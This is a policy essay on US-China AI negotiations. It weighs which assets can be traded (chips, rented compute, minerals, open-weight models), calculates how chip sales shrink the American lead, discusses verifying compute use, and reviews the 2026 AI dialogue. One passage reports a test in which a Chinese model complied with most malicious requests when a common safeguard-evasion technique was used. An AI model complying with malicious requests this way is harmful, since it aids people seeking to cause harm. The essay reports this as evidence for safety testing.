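A government can give up part of its AI lead in return for something it wants more, such as a joint limit on AI development or a promise to test models before release. An advantage is useful in such a bargain if the government can offer it, withhold it, measure how much it has handed over, and take it back if the other side cheats.

### What a government can trade

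| Asset | Offer? | Withhold? | Count? | Take back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for sale | Yes | Yes, apart from smuggling | Yes, if the sale needs a license | No, but later deliveries can stop |
| Rented chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the operator's records | Yes, by closing the account |
| Methods | Yes, but only once | For some months | No | No |
| Researchers | Only permission to travel and work | In part | Heads, but not what they know | No |
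| Access to closed models | Yes | Yes, apart from resellers | Roughly | Yes |
| Open-weight models | Yes | Only before release | Downloads, but not use | No |

Access to rented chips meets every test for leverage, and China wants it. Before the American rental rule of November 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) forecast that overseas data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. American officials can now license or refuse this access case by case, so they can offer or withhold it in negotiations.

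Methods are hard to trade. Buyers can't judge what an idea is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no reason to offer anything for it. Companies also own most of the valuable methods, so a government would have to persuade them to give these up. Methods for testing and controlling models are an exception, because the leader gains if its rival uses them too. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing even these methods can reduce the lead, since some, such as training on human feedback, make models both safer and more useful.

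Governments can trade visas and exit permits, but not the researchers themselves. An American offer to admit more Chinese graduate students might not appeal to Beijing, which is trying to keep its AI talent at home.

A government that controls access to closed models has leverage over anyone who depends on them, but customers who expect this may choose open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. According to Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in both the U.S. and China, Chinese open-weight models are becoming the standard platform for national AI projects in the 150 partner countries of China's Belt and Road infrastructure program (*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Asia Society).

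### What a sale of chips costs the seller

Suppose China has two million H100-equivalents, roughly its stock at the end of 2025, and the United States has ten times as many. If Washington lets China buy two million more, the ratio falls from 10 to 5. At fifteenfold yearly growth of effective compute, the conversion formula gives the price:

ln(10 / 5) / ln(15) = 0.26 years, or 3.1 months of lead.

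| Chips sold to China | Ratio afterwards | Lead by the formula | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10.2 months | None |
| 1 million | 6.7 | 8.4 months | 1.8 months |
| 2 million | 5 | 7.1 months | 3.1 months |
| 4 million | 3.3 | 5.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 8 million | 2 | 3.1 months | 7.1 months |

The first million chips sold to China shorten the American lead the most, because they add the most to China's stock in percentage terms. The loss is larger if factories are already working at full capacity, since every chip that goes to China is then one that an American company doesn't get. In that case, selling two million chips would cut the ratio of American to Chinese compute to 4.5 and shorten the lead by 3.5 months.

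The sale shortens the American lead in months by about 30 percent, but it halves the American advantage in deployment, because the number of AI workers each country can run depends directly on its chips.

A single delivery matters less as time passes. If other purchases increased both countries' stocks 3.3-fold in a year, the United States would have 66 million chips and China would have 8.6 million instead of 6.6 million. The sale would then shorten the US lead by a little over one month. A government can't take chips back, but it can undo much of their effect by stopping deliveries. For the same reason, a rival has little to lose by breaking an agreement once the last shipment has arrived.

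Whether selling chips is worth the lost lead depends on what the leader gets in return. By the same formula, a leader with ten times the chips loses 2.4 months of lead if it pauses alone for six months, and 4.9 months if it pauses alone for a year. Selling two million chips to persuade China to join the pause would lose the leader more time than pausing alone for six months, but less than pausing alone for a year. The losses are equal for a pause of about seven and a half months. Apart from its effect on the lead, a joint pause would delay dangerous capabilities in China, which an American pause alone cannot do.

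Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, which cites a House committee. If all of these were H200s and all arrived, they would shorten the American lead by about 1.7 months. The administration promised strict conditions to calm fears that the chips would strengthen China's military. The committee says Alibaba and ByteDance commented on a draft of those conditions through Nvidia. In October, according to Reuters, a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s despite being on an American export blacklist. Controlling who ends up using the chips is therefore much harder than counting licensed sales.

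China's government may also not want the chips its companies want. Graylin notes that Beijing has required companies to get approval before buying H200s. Bessent said on November 20 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Offering H200s would therefore gain the United States little from Beijing. It would gain more by offering Blackwell chips, but would also give up more of its lead.

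### Checking what the chips are doing

A limit on AI development would require each country to know how many chips the other has and how it uses them. Counting the chips is easier, and a count shows what a site could have trained.

Huawei's site at Horinger, for example, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision used in training. If the chips achieved a third of that, the site would do 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and could complete a training run as large as GPT-5's, an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, in about four weeks. An inspector who knew only the number of chips could tell that such a run was possible, but not whether anyone had done one.

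An inspector would need to tell training apart from inference. In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model can answer a question on a small group of chips. An inspector might therefore monitor or limit the traffic between groups of chips. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because most of its computation goes into generating attempts at problems, which looks much like serving customers. American companies now use most of their compute for reinforcement learning, so a limit that covered only pretraining would miss a large part of development.

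Better methods also make any fixed limit on training compute less effective. If a treaty capped the number of operations in a training run and methods became three times as efficient each year, a model trained at the cap a year later would have three times the effective compute. To hold capability steady, negotiators would have to lower the cap by the same factor every year and agree on that factor without seeing each other's methods.

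Smuggled chips are another problem because their number is uncertain. If the true number were at the top of Epoch AI's range instead of at the median, China would have almost a million more H100-equivalents. The formula gives these chips about as much weight as the 900,000 that Washington approved. China may not have a complete list either, since smugglers don't report their sales.

The technology to check chip use is still at the prototype stage at best. IFP's August 2026 recommendations give a good idea of what is missing. Fist and colleagues want CAISI and industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium that would:

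- set up hardware testbeds that government, industry and nonprofits can use
- run prize competitions, with money from philanthropists
- coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center

They also want DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation to start research programs on verification. An inspector who could see everything a data center did could also steal the model, so a useful verification system has to show that the operator is obeying the rules without revealing much else.

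Some monitoring of another country's compute doesn't require its consent. Fist and colleagues recommend that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute unilaterally, and that the Commerce Department track where American chips are sold. Customs records, satellite images and a site's power supply can reveal a large data center, but not whether its chips are training a new model. Unilateral monitoring could therefore support a cap on the total number of chips much sooner than a cap on training.

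### What China can hold back

China's most immediate leverage is in minerals. In October 2025 it announced much wider export controls on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets for motors and weapons, then suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce with the United States. It has also suspended some curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for products from chips to military equipment. The Commerce Ministry extended that suspension on November 24, 2026, eight days after Washington published the rental rule. The Straits Times points out that Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire.

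Minerals pass most of the tests in the table. A government can sell them, withhold them and count them, and factories use them up, so buyers keep needing more. But buyers who fear a cutoff open their own mines and refineries, though these take years to build. American controls on chips similarly push China to make its own.

Electricity is a weaker bargaining asset because China can't ship it across the Pacific. Graylin reports that China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. The added power partly makes up for Huawei's weaker chips, so Beijing can wait longer for a good offer. It also makes foreign chips more valuable to China, which already has the power to run them.

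Chinese open-weight models give Beijing influence abroad. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 700 million downloads and 180,000 derivatives, by Graylin's count. Beijing can't switch off copies that people have already downloaded, but it could stop companies from publishing the next version. That would be a valuable concession to Washington if the next version were good enough at hacking to help criminals. Compliance would also be unusually easy to check because published models are public, though a deliberate leak would be harder to prove. Chinese companies would lose some of their foreign users, and developers in poorer countries would lose a source of free models.

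### Does a wide lead help the leader get an agreement?

In its May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic calls a lead in AI a prerequisite for democracies to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, and says that productive talks on AI safety are most likely when the American advantage is large. A country with a wide lead can make concessions and stay ahead, and a follower that can't expect to win soon has less reason to delay an agreement.

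Anthropic also wants such talks because only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when a common technique for getting around safeguards was used, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures explain why American negotiators would like Chinese developers to change, but they aren't evidence that a wider American lead would persuade those developers to do so.

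Fist and colleagues, writing for IFP, recommend that the United States extend its lead while preparing to cooperate with China. They want it to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. They present this as keeping the option of cooperation open, so the preparations would be worthwhile even if no agreement followed.

But a follower has good reason to refuse a freeze. If both countries stopped today, China would stay behind for as long as the freeze lasted. A cap at some future level of capability would suit China much better, because the leader would have to stop there first and China could catch up. The leader would lose its whole lead under that cap, so the two countries would want different agreements, and the wider the lead, the further apart their positions would be.

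A wide lead can also make the leader less interested in an agreement. Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Two hunters can work together to catch a stag that feeds both for four weeks, or each can catch a hare that feeds him for one week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so he should join the stag hunt only if he thinks the other is more than 25 percent likely to join too. If one hunter is good enough at catching hares to feed himself for three weeks, he should join only if he thinks the other is more than 75 percent likely to join.

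A leader in AI, like the better hunter, expects to do well alone, and Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September fits that expectation. Verification helps by making each side more confident in the other. Graylin himself thinks the national-security part of the competition is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat whatever the other does. Verification matters even more there, because trust alone doesn't remove the temptation.

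The failure of the Baruch Plan is some evidence that agreements need rough parity. The United States proposed the plan in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. An international authority would control atomic energy, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949.

However, countries do sometimes accept an unequal deal. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Battleships were easy to count, as large clusters of chips are, and Japan also avoided a building race it couldn't afford. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. China might likewise leave an agreement that fixed a ratio of chips once it could make its own.

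The other main objection is that withholding chips uses up the leverage they give. Graylin writes that as the two countries' technologies separate, there will be "less leverage for future negotiations". Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* make a similar argument. Ma Jihua said that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips, and another analyst said that chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon can already handle many inference tasks. Global Times belongs to the Chinese state, which wants Americans to think the controls are futile. Yet the article also quotes the telecom expert Xiang Ligang, who expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last "for quite some time" and names advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

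Anthropic replies that China's drive to make its own chips began years before the controls, with programs such as Made in China 2025. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that importing American chips would not slow this effort. If that is right, selling chips to China would not keep it dependent for long, and withholding them would do little to speed up its independence. Beijing's own restrictions on the H200 support this view.

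The leverage from chips will probably last until China has advanced lithography machines, which Epoch AI doesn't expect before the 2030s. A government that wanted to trade chips for an agreement would have to do it before then, and IFP's verifiable data center hasn't been built yet.

### What the talks of 2026 have produced

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks could give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. If they are right, the United States gains from talking even without an agreement, and presumably China does too.

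The first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, China's Commerce Ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments formally established the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The two governments also agreed on a communication channel for serious AI incidents. The channel may have come first because it needs no verification and doesn't reduce either side's lead.

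Chinese officials speak mainly of shared rules. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Asked about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive groups, Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reports. Neither statement mentions a pause or a limit on training. A country that is behind gains more from having a say in the rules than from stopping.

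At the Shenzhen summit on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), has Xi speaking more generally of keeping AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. Outsiders can count chips, but they can't see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's. The new understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, that humans should control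 the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is no easier to check.

Chips were an issue at the same summits, but apparently not as something to trade for AI safety. The White House and China's State Council both described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentioned chips in the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. Washington issued the rental rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

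Beijing connects chips to the wider relationship. Its Commerce Ministry said the new chip rules violated understandings between the two leaders, meaning the trade truce, and warned of countermeasures, but it has so far held off. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that China was showing patience while Washington decided what it wanted, and that "we do have many options". Meanwhile, Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang, one of the most prominent American supporters of chip sales to China, as chief executive after Trump lobbied for his return.

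The AI dialogue is also tied to the trade talks. The same officials lead both, and they were preparing the next session, set for November 27, under the trade mechanism. The two governments could easily exchange chips for commitments on AI if they wanted to, but a quarrel over chips or minerals could also stop the safety talks.
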